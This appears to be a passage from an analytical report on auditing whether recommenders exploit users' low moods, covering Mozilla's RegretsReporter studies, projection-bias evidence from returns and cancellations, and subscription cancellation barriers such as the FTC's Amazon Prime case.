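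Mozilla answered the objection about volume by dividing the reports about each kind of video by the number of videos of that kind that volunteers watched. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched and 9.6 of every 10,000 they watched after searching. Mozilla describes the first rate as 40% higher, though the published figures give 45%.

The gap between recommendations and searches still has other possible explanations. People search for things they already want, so even a good recommender might do worse than a search box. An audit of mood targeting also has to compare two recommenders, and this gap doesn't measure the difference between them.

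The way Mozilla recruited volunteers may also have widened the gap. A campaign text reposted in *Mozilla Foundation expands its program to report toxic Youtube recommendations* invited people to send in "recommended videos that you regret watching" and gave pseudoscience and anti-LGBTQ+ content as examples. Someone who had read this might not bother to report a bad search result. Suppose 139 of every 10,000 videos are regrettable, whichever way people find them. If volunteers report 10% of the regrettable recommendations and 6.9% of the regrettable search results, the reported rates would be 13.9 and 9.6 per 10,000. A fairly small difference in reporting habits could account for the whole gap.

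The rates also depend on how long Mozilla kept counting a volunteer's viewing. Many people left the extension installed and forgot about it, so Mozilla stopped counting a volunteer's videos after 56 days without a report and resumed if they made one. It chose this cut-off because 91% of the people who ever reported a video did so within 56 days of installing the extension.

Suppose a volunteer watches 10 videos a day for 280 days and reports only one, on the first day. Counting all 2,800 videos gives a rate of 3.6 regrets per 10,000 videos. The 56-day rule counts only 560 videos, which raises the rate to 17.9. The lower rate is right if the volunteer had nothing else to report, but the higher one is closer to the truth if they forgot about the extension after two months. The rule should affect recommended and searched videos about equally, so the ratio between their rates is more trustworthy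 than either rate alone.

Volunteers reported 13.9 videos per 10,000. Mozilla takes some reassurance from the fact that this is no higher than YouTube's own estimate that about 17 in every 10,000 views are of videos that break its rules. But most of the reported videos did not break the rules. If 12.2% of the reported recommendations were unfit, volunteers reported only 13.9 × 0.122 = 1.7 unfit videos per 10,000. Unless they came across far fewer such videos than other people do, they reported about a tenth of them. Some viewers enjoy conspiracy videos and would not have regretted watching them.

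### Who reports, and what they mean by regret

People who install a tool for complaining about YouTube probably have more complaints than the average viewer. They also have to remember the tool when they see a bad video and bother to fill in a form. Weighting the volunteers to match YouTube's users by age and country would not correct for how annoyed they are. With sampled surveys, the auditor at least knows who received the question and did not answer.

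Differences in reporting habits are hard to tell apart from differences in recommendations. Mozilla found 17.5 regrets per 10,000 videos in countries where English is not the main language, compared with 11.0 in English-speaking ones. YouTube may well recommend worse videos in Portuguese than in English, as Mozilla suspects. But Mozilla also mentions cultural differences in how readily people complain, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. An auditor who found more reports from people in a low mood would have the same difficulty, because low mood might make people readier to complain or too tired to file a report.

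Volunteers may also get tired of reporting. Mozilla planned to study whether people reported less often after their first report, but its data did not allow this. If reporting does drop off, the regret rate will fall over time even when the recommendations stay the same. A shop that changed its recommender three months into a study could then wrongly attribute the fall to the change.

Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people could report any kind of bad experience. This was reasonable for a campaign meant to discover what kinds of harm exist, but it makes the reports hard to add up. Some volunteers were annoyed by videos that contradicted their beliefs, which doesn't mean that watching them left the volunteers worse off. The form also collected complaints while people were still on the page, so it could miss viewers who enjoyed a video at the time and regretted it later. The web summary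 of Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* acknowledges that some regrets emerge only after weeks or months of recommendations.

### The 2022 experiment

Mozilla's second study tested whether YouTube's feedback controls do what users expect. For this study, Mozilla rebuilt the extension to put a "stop recommending" button on every recommended video. *Does This Button Work?* describes the results from 22,722 volunteers, who took part between December 2021 and June 2022.

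The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups with equal probability. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel", or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. The fifth group had a placebo button. The sixth group had no button, which let Mozilla check whether having one led people to give more feedback.

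Mozilla measured how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to one the volunteer had rejected, and called these bad recommendations. Research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos by hand, and Mozilla used a machine-learning model to classify the rest of the 163 million pairs. The model must have made mistakes in every group, and random errors of that kind would tend to make the controls look less effective than they are.

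The placebo group is necessary because people's recommendations change anyway. Someone who rejects a football video at the end of a tournament will probably see fewer football videos the following month, whether or not YouTube acts on the feedback. Compared with the placebo, the four controls had these effects:

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented | Bad recommendations remaining for every 100 with the placebo |
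|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

Even the most effective control left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place. A YouTube spokesperson replied that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The spokesperson also said that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work.

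YouTube reasonably objects to Mozilla's definition of a bad recommendation. Someone who dislikes one cooking video may still want to see others, and Mozilla concedes that a single piece of negative feedback need not remove a whole topic. The objection concerns how strong the controls should be, but it does not undermine the measured differences between them, because Mozilla used the same definition in every group.

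### What randomisation fixes

Randomisation makes volunteer data much more useful. The 2022 participants were probably as unrepresentative as those in 2021, and more irritated with YouTube than most people. But each person's button sent a randomly assigned signal, so the groups should have been about equally irritated. A difference between them larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the signal. Self-selection still limits how far the result applies to other users, who might press the button less often or for different reasons.

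The experiment also asked less of its volunteers. Once someone had rejected a video, the extension recorded all their later recommendations automatically, so the outcome did not depend on anyone remembering to complain again. About 27% of the participants rejected at least one video, even though a sixth of them had no button, whereas only 4.4% of the people who installed the first version ever reported one. (The two shares are not quite comparable, because everyone in the second study had opted into it.)

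Volunteers can still leave a randomised study, and they may leave some groups faster than others. One reviewer on Mozilla's *Отзывы на RegretsReporter*, the Russian version of the review page, was furious that they might be in a group without a button and that Mozilla still wanted them to keep the extension for at least a month. If many people like this uninstalled it, the remaining volunteers in that group would be unusually patient. An auditor should report how many people dropped out of each group and include everyone in the analysis for as long as their data allow.

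Pressing the button also differs from reporting a regret. The button sat on the thumbnail, so people could reject videos they had never watched, and some rejected videos by accident. A reviewer on Mozilla's *Reviews for RegretsReporter* said their trackpad had registered a click on a video they liked, with no way to undo it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what happens after a user rejects a recommendation, but much weaker evidence about what people regret after accepting one.

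### RegretsReporter today

People can apparently still install the extension in Firefox, but Mozilla's research with it seems to have ended. The extension's entry in the Firefox store, Mozilla's *RegretsReporter*, lists a latest version from December 2022. The project page, Mozilla's *YouTube*, lists the research as current work and offers the data for download, but the last milestone there is the September 2022 report. Engadget (2024) reported that the Mozilla Foundation closed its separate advocacy division in November 2024, though the foundation said it would continue to do advocacy.

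Users disagree about whether the extension still does anything. One reviewer saw only a message thanking them for taking part, while another said it still removed annoying videos. The Chrome version may no longer be available. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome's store removed all extensions built on an older technical standard on 31 August 2026. This extension was last updated in 2022, so it could easily be among them.

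An extension that depends on someone else's website needs ongoing repair as that site changes. Mozilla's *RegretsReporter version history* records that Mozilla had to release an update in June 2021 because changes to YouTube had broken the extension's basic functions. If such a fault disables the reporting form while the extension keeps counting videos, the audit's regret rate will fall and the recommender will seem to have improved even if it has not changed.

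### User-led auditing in 2026

Recent work on user-led auditing has turned from recommenders to chatbots and other generative AI. In 2025, Deng and colleagues built WeAudit, a system in which users examine generative AI together and report harms to its developers. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that even this kind of audit usually consults people at fixed points, such as after the harm has occurred. Cha proposes letting users mark a harmful moment during the interaction, explain it if they wish, and revise their view later. The paper does not test this proposal.

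Cha argues that a personalised system behaves differently with each user, so an auditor who tests it with invented users who have no history will miss harms that develop over time. The same reasoning applies to mood targeting, because a test account with no history of low moods won't reveal what a recommender does when a user feels low.

For a mood audit, though, reports made on the spot have the same weakness as ratings at the checkout, because Cha is concerned with harms that people can recognise for themselves and feel bad about. Letting people revise a judgement is therefore more useful to the audit than letting them flag a moment.

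Cha also wants the reports to change what the system does next, so that users benefit from their own work. This would be fairer to volunteers, who may now get nothing back for their reporting. But in an experiment it would alter the policy the auditor is trying to measure, and the group with more complaints would get more corrections. An auditor could hold the reports back until the experiment ends, as long as volunteers know this when they join and none of the reports reveals an urgent danger.

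Cha also worries that people whom a system serves badly have to correct it more often, and may have to disclose more about themselves to do so. In a mood audit, the greatest burden would fall on people who are often in a low mood, and they would have to share sensitive information. If they drop out sooner than others, the audit loses its most important participants.

### What a mood audit would add

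RegretsReporter did not record how volunteers felt. Mozilla's *Privacy Notice* for the second version lists the time of each recommendation, the volunteer's comments and their use of the feedback buttons, but no measure of mood. The time of a recommendation is an unreliable proxy for mood, since many people feel good late at night. It would be better for the extension to ask volunteers at random moments how they feel. This would be slow, because someone who feels low one evening in ten and gets one question a week would report a low evening only about five times a year. The auditor should ask the question equally often in every group, since drawing people's attention to their mood might change what they choose.

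About a week later, the extension could pick some of the recommendations the volunteer accepted, again at random, and ask whether they would still accept them. Volunteers would not have to notice a regret and decide to report it, and the auditor would know how many questions went unanswered. The answers would also include good experiences, which RegretsReporter's form did not collect.

The state-blind policy is the hardest part for outsiders to supply. An extension cannot remove the mood signal from a company's recommender, and hiding all recommendations would create the wrong comparison. The extension might approximate a state-blind policy by saving the items a site recommends to a volunteer on ordinary afternoons, then randomly showing either those items or the site's current recommendations on evenings when the volunteer's mood is low. However, some saved items would be out of date, and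 the afternoon recommendations might also depend on mood.

Enough people might take part to supply the roughly 1,700 answers per group that the survey example needs. If an auditor split 22,722 volunteers into two groups, only 15% of each group would have to answer once about something they accepted on a low evening.

RegretsReporter is a browser extension that works only on desktop computers, so it can't see what a phone app recommends. Someone who buys a blanket in bed is probably using a phone. Volunteers could forward their receipts and return confirmations instead. The auditor would learn less about what was on the screen but more about whether the buyer kept the blanket.

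## Product returns and cooling-off cancellations as evidence of mistakes made in a passing state

Shops record every return, so an auditor with the order data doesn't need customers to answer a survey or remember to complain. Returning an item also takes more effort than complaining. Someone who sends back a weighted blanket has to repack it, print a label and take it to a courier. They usually do this several days after ordering, when the mood that made the blanket attractive has probably passed. They have judged the same item in two different states and reversed their earlier judgement.

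Economists have used product returns to test for projection bias, the mistake of expecting one's current tastes to last. They have mostly studied the effects of weather. Like mood, weather changes what people want, but shoppers can't cause it.

### Why mistaken purchases come back

Lecture slides by Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, work through the case of a winter coat. The coat is worth μ₁ to the buyer today and μ̄ on an average day, and it lasts *T* days. A buyer who predicts correctly should be willing to pay

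μ₁ + (*T* − 1) μ̄

while a buyer with projection bias of strength α is willing to pay

μ₁ + (*T* − 1) [μ̄ + α(μ₁ − μ̄)]

Suppose the coat lasts 100 days and is worth $1 on an average day and $2 on a very cold one, and α is 0.5. On a very cold day the coat is worth 2 + 99 × 1 = $101, but the buyer thinks it is worth 2 + 99 × 1.5 = $150.50. If the price is $120, they order it. On a mild day, when wearing the coat is worth only 20 cents, they would think it was worth $59.60 and not order it.

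Whether the buyer keeps the coat depends on the weather when it arrives. On an average day they value it at $100, so a refund would leave them $20 better off, minus the trouble of sending it back. On another very cold day they still think it is worth about $150 and keep it. Returns should therefore be more common for coats ordered on cold days and less common for coats that arrive on cold days.

The order date matters because it affects who buys. People who order a coat on a mild day underestimate how useful it will be but still want it enough to pay for it, and they rarely change their minds. Cold weather adds buyers who want the coat less.

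Returns miss mistakes that cost the buyer less than sending the product back. A buyer who overpaid for a coat by $20 will keep it if returning it would cost $25 in time and postage.

### Winter clothes ordered on cold days

*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) tested the prediction about order dates with data on about 2 million catalogue orders of cold-weather items. Buyers were 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it (10°F instead of 40°F, for example).

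Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, restate this relative increase as 0.57 percentage points, which implies that buyers normally returned about 14.4% of these items. The colder date therefore raises returns from about 144 to about 150 per 1,000 orders.

Buyers who predicted their own tastes correctly would, if anything, be less likely to return a coat ordered on a cold day, because cold days tend to come in runs and they would probably get to wear it soon. Conlin and colleagues also fitted a model of projection bias to the data and estimated α at about 0.5, which means buyers' predictions fell roughly halfway between their present tastes and their actual future ones. If α were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the user in the earlier blanket example would predict an ordinary-evening value of $57.50 and probably not pay $60.

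Six extra returns per 1,000 orders is a small effect for such a large change in temperature. More buyers than that may have made a mistake, since some will have kept clothes they didn't want, but the auditor can't tell how many. To detect an effect this small, an auditor would also need about 61,000 orders in each group, by the same standard that called for about 1,700 survey answers in each. A large shop has that many orders, but a group of volunteers forwarding their receipts does not.

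### Health insurance bought on smoggy days

Insurance buyers often have a cooling-off period, a fixed time after purchase in which they may cancel without penalty. Cancelling takes less effort than returning a parcel, so cancellations should reveal smaller mistakes than returns do.

Chang, Huang and Wang (2018), in *Something in the Air*, studied health insurance in China, where air pollution varies a great deal from day to day. They compared each day's pollution with the number of contracts sold that day. They then looked at whether buyers were more likely to cancel when pollution during the cooling-off period was lower than on the day of the order. One smoggy day has very little bearing on how much medical care someone will need over the life of a policy, so if people are choosing sensibly, these changes in pollution should have little effect on sales or cancellations.

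When pollution was one standard deviation higher, the number of contracts sold that day was 7.2% higher. A fall in pollution of one standard deviation after the order raised a buyer's probability of cancelling by 4.0%.

The abstract gives no baseline for the cancellation figure and does not make clear whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If 5% of buyers normally cancel, a 4% relative increase would raise the rate to 5.2%, while a four-point increase would raise it to 9%. An auditor would need to know which is meant before using the figure to plan the size of a study.

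### Cars and cinema tickets

Busse and colleagues looked for the same mistake in more expensive purchases, using more than 40 million sales from about a fifth of new-car dealerships in the United States. They compared the weather with the normal weather for that place and time of year, because people have a good reason to buy a convertible in spring.

When the temperature was 20 degrees above normal, convertibles' share of vehicle sales rose by 0.22 percentage points from a base of 2.6%, a relative increase of 8.5%. A snowstorm of about 10 inches raised the share of four-wheel drives by about 2 percentage points over the next two to three weeks, from a base of 33.5%. Owners were more likely to trade a vehicle in quickly if they had bought it in abnormal weather. Trading in a nearly new car usually costs much more than returning a coat by post, so quick trade-ins probably reflect large mistakes.

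Busse and colleagues found that the weather also influenced buyers who had owned a convertible before. Some buyers might learn from a test drive on a warm day that they enjoy open-top driving, but previous owners had much less to learn.

Buchheim and Kolaska (2016), in *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor-Movie Tickets*, studied advance ticket sales at an outdoor cinema in Munich. Each ticket was for a particular evening, and the cinema showed the film whatever the weather and gave no refunds. Advance orders were 40 to 50% higher on completely clear days than on completely cloudy ones, even when the film was weeks away. The weather on the day of purchase barely helped predict the weather on the night of the film, and free forecasts were available.

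Buyers could not return their tickets, but they could stay at home. For 2009 to 2011 the cinema had records of which tickets people used. After allowing for the forecast and the weather on the night, Buchheim and Kolaska estimated these shares of unused tickets:

| Advance orders included | Bought under full cloud | Bought in full sun |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 13% |
| Less sun on the day of the film than on the day of purchase | 12% | 21% |
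| Less sun before the film than the forecast implied | 17% | 26% |
| Rain on the day of the film | 21% | 29% |

The difference for all orders could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a mistake comes from evenings with disappointing weather, and even there the result for rainy days is only weakly significant. A result that appears only in selected parts of the data deserves less trust than one that appears in all of it, although it makes sense that buyers would waste more tickets on bad evenings.

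### Projection bias or a reminder?

Sunshine might also lead people to buy cinema tickets by reminding them of the cinema. If the people who needed reminding were less keen on going, they would waste more tickets, and the table would look the same even if nobody had mispredicted their own tastes.

Buchheim and Kolaska show how careless those extra customers would have to be. Suppose people place 100 orders in cloudy weather and 147 in sunshine, in line with the estimated effect. At the rates in the second row of the table, they waste 12 of the 100 orders and about 31 of the 147. If the weather changed only the number of buyers, about 19 of the 47 extra orders, or 40%, would have gone unused. That rate is high but not impossible. Repeat customers responded to the sun about as strongly as everyone else, which is some evidence against the idea that sunshine attracts mainly half-hearted buyers.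 Buchheim and Kolaska conclude that the data fit a reminder, projection bias, or a belief that the good weather will last.

The insurance result is disputed in a similar way. CUHK Business School's *Does Air Pollution Prompt People to Purchase Insurance?* describes a study by Jaimie Lien and co-authors, who compared pollution levels with sales of nearly 2 million policies in almost 260 Chinese cities between 2012 and 2016. They too found that people bought more supplemental health insurance when pollution rose. For critical illness cover, however, pollution changed when people bought but not how many policies they bought overall. Media coverage of the harm done by pollution best explained the timing. Lien and her co-authors conclude that smog reminds households of a real need.

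They also surveyed more than 1,000 people and found no sign that people expected future pollution to resemble current pollution, which they took as evidence against projection bias. This does not settle the matter, because Loewenstein and colleagues' formula describes a mistake about enjoyment. Busse and colleagues distinguish wrongly predicting how much one will enjoy something when the weather changes from wrongly expecting today's weather to last. Someone can know that the smog will clear by Friday and still overestimate how much they will care about health insurance then.

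Other studies do suggest that attention matters. In *Public Pollution Information and Private Health Insurance Purchase*, Chen, Yuan and Zhang used the gradual introduction of real-time pollution monitoring across China and found that higher pollution made people more likely to buy private health insurance once the readings were public. *Risk attention and insurance uptake* reports that when Covid drew Chinese consumers' attention to the cost of critical illnesses, sales of critical illness insurance rose, but applications that never became contracts rose by more. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* reports that hot weather led people to buy more air conditioners, search less before buying and choose less efficient units, which models of memory and attention can explain.

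A reminder could also explain why people cancel. If they think about illness only while they can see the smog, they may cancel when the air clears, although they need the insurance as much as before. Chang and colleagues found the most support for projection bias combined with salience, meaning how strongly something stands out when people choose.

An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute to find out whether a recommender is exploiting people, because that depends on how well off they end up, whatever the psychology. But the answer does affect how the auditor should count purchases and interpret returns.

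Suppose the mood-aware policy sells 30 more blankets per 1,000 low-mood users than the state-blind policy does on the same evening. If 20 of those buyers would have bought the same blanket within a month anyway, the policy has added only 10 purchases and brought the other 20 forward. An auditor who stops counting that night will treat all 30 as additional. To avoid this error, the auditor needs to follow purchases under both policies for several weeks. Busse and colleagues did a similar check that warm weather had not merely moved convertible sales from one week to another.

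A return also shows only that the buyer's judgement changed. The later judgement is usually better under projection bias, because the buyer will be in an ordinary mood for most of the time they own the blanket, but the earlier one may be better under the reminder account. Someone who has slept badly for years might order a blanket on a miserable evening, then return it on a cheerful afternoon when sleep seems unimportant. The auditor could tell these cases apart by asking some of the people who returned a blanket whether they still have the problem they bought it for.

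### A return regression for mood

The same design can be used for mood if the auditor knows how buyers felt when they ordered and when the parcel arrived. The probability that a buyer returns an item is then

Pr(return) = *a* + β*L*(order) + γ*L*(delivery) + controls

*L*(order) is 1 if the buyer was in a low mood when ordering and 0 otherwise, and *L*(delivery) is defined the same way for the buyer's mood on the day of delivery. The controls would include the item, its price, the season and how often the buyer returned things in the past.

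Projection bias predicts that β is above zero and γ is below zero for anything that a low mood makes more attractive. A buyer who orders a blanket in a low mood overestimates its value and is more likely to send it back. If they are in a low mood when it arrives, it still looks attractive and they are more likely to keep it. Both signs should reverse for something a low mood makes less attractive, such as a gym membership. This reversal would be good evidence for projection bias, because most other explanations do not predict it.

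The auditor needs both mood terms because moods can last. Suppose buyers return 10% of blankets when their mood is ordinary on both days, β is 4 percentage points and γ is −5. The return rates are then:

| | Ordinary mood at delivery | Low mood at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mood at order | 10% | 5% |
| Low mood at order | 14% | 9% |

If 60% of people who order in a low mood are also in a low mood at delivery, compared with 20% of other buyers, the overall return rates are 11% for the first group and 9% for the second. An auditor who ignored mood at delivery would see a difference of 2 percentage points and miss half of the effect.

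Chang and colleagues' result on cancellations concerns the change in pollution between the order and the cooling-off period. A mood audit that used only the change in mood would force β and γ to be equal in size and opposite in sign. Estimating them separately is better because γ is much harder to interpret.

### Why mood at delivery is ambiguous

Low mood can also leave people without the energy to send things back. A buyer who no longer wants the blanket may keep it because packing it up feels like too much effort. This would make γ negative too, so a negative γ is not by itself evidence of projection bias.

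Pollution seems to have a comparable effect on loan repayments. VoxChina's *Air Pollution, Financial Mistakes, and Credit Allocation* reports that borrowers on a Chinese lending platform were more likely to miss payments on polluted days, and caught up once the air improved. They presumably owed and intended to pay the same amount, but put it off. A person in a low mood could easily put off returning a purchase in the same way, and the shop may stop accepting it after 30 days.

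If people return the blanket once they feel better, that doesn't show why they didn't return it sooner. They may have been too tired to post it, or they may have still liked it when it arrived and only later seen that they didn't need it.

A comparison with items whose appeal shouldn't depend on mood would be more useful. The air-conditioner study included a check of this kind, and found that temperature had no effect on sales of appliances whose usefulness doesn't depend on the weather. In a mood audit, phone chargers could play that part. Suppose buyers who ordered in a low mood return these shares of their purchases:

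| | Ordinary mood at delivery | Low mood at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chargers | 8% | 6% |
| Comfort goods | 16% | 9% |

Low mood at delivery cuts charger returns by a quarter, which is probably a matter of energy. If lack of energy has the same effect on comfort goods, it would reduce their return rate from 16% to 12%. Projection bias could explain the remaining fall from 12% to 9%. (The assumption that tiredness affects both kinds of return equally is a weak point, since a blanket is a good deal harder to post than a charger.)

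Low mood might also raise γ by making people find fault with whatever arrives. An auditor should therefore rely mainly on β and use γ to correct for moods that last.

The app may have no estimate of a buyer's mood at delivery, because it can infer mood only when the buyer opens it, and someone who feels very low may not open a shopping app that day. An analysis that leaves these buyers out would miss many of the people the auditor cares about most.

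### Weather is external, but inferred mood is not

The small effect that Conlin and colleagues found is informative because a shopper's finances and habits don't affect the temperature. Once the analysis accounts for place and season, people who order on unusually cold days should differ from people who order on milder ones only in how the cold affects their choices.

Mood has causes that can also lead to returns. Suppose mood has no effect at all, but people who are short of money return 25% of their purchases and everyone else returns 10%. Half of the people who order in a low mood are short of money, compared with a tenth of the others. The return rates are

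low mood at order: 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 10% = 17.5%

ordinary mood at order: 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 10% = 11.5%

The regression would give a β of 6 points, even though these buyers returned their purchases because they needed the money. Controlling for financial trouble would remove the error, but a shop rarely knows which buyers are in financial trouble.

Comparing each buyer's low-mood orders with the same buyer's other orders would control for stable differences between people, such as a habit of returning half of what they buy, but not for changes in a buyer's life, such as a job loss that leaves them both miserable and short of money.

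The app also doesn't observe mood directly. If it infers a low mood from slow scrolling at midnight, β will include the effects of anything else that distinguishes slow midnight scrollers, such as tiredness or alcohol. The items it shows may also affect the inference, because people scroll differently through different items.

Rain is external, but using it as a substitute for mood has two problems. It changes what people buy for ordinary reasons unrelated to mood, and Lucas and Lawless's survey result suggests that it may hardly affect their mood.

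Even a trustworthy β would describe buyers in a low mood rather than the recommender, because people in a low mood can also make bad purchases in a shop that doesn't detect mood. To find out what the mood signal adds, the auditor still needs the randomised comparison with the state-blind policy, this time with returns as the outcome.

### Returns that have nothing to do with regret

People often return products for reasons other than having misjudged their future tastes. They return shoes that don't fit and lamps that arrive broken. Some order the same slippers in three sizes, intending to keep one pair, and are happy even though they return two-thirds of their order. Others wear a dress to a wedding and then claim a refund.

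If returns for reasons such as size or faults are equally common among orders made in both moods, they make β harder to estimate but don't bias it. They do make the effect look smaller in relative terms. In the catalogue study, people returned 14.4% of cold-weather items. Suppose that only 2 percentage points of this reflected a change of mind. The extra 0.57 points would then be a 4% rise in all returns, but a rise of more than a quarter in returns due to a change of mind. An auditor should report the effect in percentage points, which don't depend on how many items people return for other reasons.

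Comparisons of return rates between moods are biased when mood changes what people buy. Suppose people return 25% of clothes, often because of sizing, and 5% of everything else, whatever their mood. If clothes make up 60% of low-mood orders and 40% of other orders, the return rates will be 17% and 13%. The 4-point difference comes entirely from the larger share of clothes in low-mood orders. Comparing returns of the same item, or at least the same kind of item, removes this error.

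Shops often ask why a buyer is returning something, and an auditor can use the answers to set aside returns that were obviously due to the wrong size. But buyers don't always answer honestly. If the shop pays the postage only for faulty goods, some buyers who have changed their minds will report a fault. It is safer to publish the result for all returns next to the result for changes of mind. When someone orders the same item in several sizes, the auditor can record whether they kept at least one.

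Some returns reflect real regret unrelated to mood detection. A countdown timer or a persuasive host on a shopping livestream can rush people in any mood. If the shop uses countdowns more often late at night, when more of its users are in a low mood, β will include the effect of the countdowns.

### If the shop trains on returns

A lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare suggests paying car salespeople only for cars that customers don't return, so that they have no reason to push convertibles on every sunny day. A shopping app could similarly train its recommender on purchases that buyers keep rather than on all purchases, because the app would gain nothing from selling a blanket that the buyer soon returns.

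A recommender rewarded only for purchases that people keep would still be rewarded for sales to people who regret a purchase but don't return it. Suppose 7 in 100 people whose low moods last an evening buy a blanket and 30% of those buyers return it, leaving 4.9 kept blankets per 100 people. Among people whose low moods last for weeks, 6 in 100 buy the blanket but only 10% of those buyers return it, leaving 5.4. The recommender would learn to show the blanket more to people with long low moods. If they kept it because they were too exhausted to send it back, the app's return rate would fall as it sold more to the people least able to undo a mistake.

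## Refunds and subscription cancellations when the seller controls the exit

Cancelling a subscription or getting a refund for a digital purchase depends much more on the seller than returning a physical product such as a blanket does. The seller decides how visible the charge is, whether a refund is possible, and how many screens the customer has to click through. A low cancellation rate may mean that customers are happy, or that they can't work out how to cancel.

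Suppose that on a bad evening the shopping app recommends a $10-a-month sleep-sounds subscription instead of the blanket. The user signs up, is sleeping normally by the weekend and never opens it again. Nothing arrives in the post to remind them of the subscription, and the payments continue until they cancel.

### Four steps to a recorded cancellation

The company records a cancellation only if the subscriber notices the charge, wants to stop paying, has the seller's permission to stop, and completes the steps. The observed rate is the product of four probabilities:

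Pr(recorded cancellation) = *n* × *r* × *a* × *c*

Here *n* is the share of subscribers who notice the charge during the audit period, and *r* is the share of those who want to cancel. The seller allows a share *a* of them to cancel, and a share *c* of those allowed to cancel complete the steps. The same formula works for refunds.

Suppose the app redesigns its cancellation page in the same month that its recommendations get worse:

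| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the charge (*n*) | 60% | 60% |
| Want out (*r*) | 10% | 20% |
| Allowed out (*a*) | 90% | 90% |
| Complete the steps (*c*) | 80% | 30% |
| Recorded cancellations per 1,000 subscribers | 43 | 32 |

True regret has doubled, yet recorded cancellations have fallen by a quarter. An auditor who saw only the last row would congratulate the company.

The 32 people who managed to cancel are also an unrepresentative sample. Someone who mildly regrets the subscription will give up at the third screen, while someone who is furious or short of money will persist. The auditor may conclude that regret is rare but intense when it is actually common.

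### How often subscribers notice

The best estimates of inattention come from a natural experiment with payment cards. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the customer usually has to give the new details to every service that charges it. A subscription that would otherwise continue automatically then ends if the customer does nothing.

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used payment card replacements to study ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, security and newspaper services. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose card was replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. In an ordinary month, 2% of the original subscribers left, compared with 8% per month around a replacement. The true jump was probably sharper, because the data did not show exactly which month the new card took over.

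Einav and colleagues checked whether some people had moved their spending to another card. They found that spending on the replaced cards soon recovered almost completely, and that the number of grocery transactions was the same before and after replacement.

They then fitted two models to the data. In the inattention model, a subscriber's net benefit from the service (its value minus its price) drifts from month to month:

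*v*(*t*) = ρ*v*(*t* − 1) + ε(*t*)

The number ρ measures how persistent tastes are, and ε is a random change. An attentive subscriber cancels when *v* falls below zero. In an ordinary month, each subscriber is attentive with probability λ, and an inattentive subscriber's subscription renews. In the month after a replacement, every subscriber is attentive.

The average estimate of λ was 0.18, and the services ranged from about 0.045 to 0.50. If attention is independent from month to month, as the model assumes, these figures give the share of subscribers who will have made at least one active decision by a given date:

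| Monthly attention (λ) | Within 3 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 (least attentive service) | 13% | 42% |
| 0.18 (average) | 45% | 91% |
| 0.50 (most attentive service) | 88% | Over 99% |

An auditor who stops counting cancellations after three months would therefore miss more than half of the decisions at an average service.

Subscribers' inattention also raised sellers' revenue by an estimated 87% on average, for a fixed set of initial subscribers. The estimated increase ranged from 14% to 230% depending on the service. At the service with the largest increase, subscriptions lasted an average of 14.2 months, but would have lasted 3.9 months if everyone had been paying attention.

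In the other model, subscribers notice every charge, but it takes effort to cancel before their card is replaced and to stay subscribed afterwards. This model fits nearly as well and implies a revenue increase of about 120%. The card data therefore don't show whether cancellations are low because *n* is low or because *c* is low. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger factor, but describe the evidence for this as circumstantial.

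The difference matters to an auditor because the two problems need different remedies. A reminder helps people who have forgotten the charge, but does little for those who remember it every month and can't face the cancellation page.

The jump in departures doesn't measure regret alone, either, because some people who wanted to keep the service will have let it lapse by accident. About 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, for whatever reason, came back within the 25-month study.

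Inertia was also stronger, and added more revenue, among the 1.4% of customers who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow. Einav and colleagues treat cash advances as a sign of low financial sophistication, but some customers may have taken them because they were short of money. In that case, some of the people with the best reasons to cancel were among the least likely to do it. The study didn't measure mood.

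### Amazon Prime

Einav and colleagues could not observe how hard each service made it to cancel. The US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), provides better evidence of obstruction in its case against Amazon. According to the FTC, Amazon enrolled millions of people in its Prime membership without their consent and knowingly made it difficult to cancel. The FTC's 2023 complaint described a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which Amazon staff called "Iliad".

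Amazon settled with the FTC in September 2025, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and provide $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. Its spokesman told PBS that the company and its executives had always followed the law. Because the case was settled, the FTC's account of the cancellation process remains an allegation, though a detailed one. The internal documents the FTC cites include a comment that leading people to unwanted subscriptions was "an unspoken cancer".

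The settlement requires Amazon to let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up, without difficulty, cost or delay. It also requires a clear button for declining Prime, in place of one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Even if members' opinion of Prime stays the same, easier cancellation should raise the cancellation rate, while clearer enrolment should lower it by keeping out people who never meant to join. An auditor who compared cancellations in 2024 and 2026 would be measuring the settlement's effects as well as members' regret.

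Abandoned cancellations are useful evidence. Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon would use its internal records to identify people who had tried and failed to cancel, and that the settlement also covers some who stayed after accepting a "save offer", a deal shown to customers who are about to leave. A company that can identify these people for refunds can also report their number to an auditor. An accepted save offer is harder to interpret than an abandoned attempt, because someone who stays at half price may be content with the new deal.

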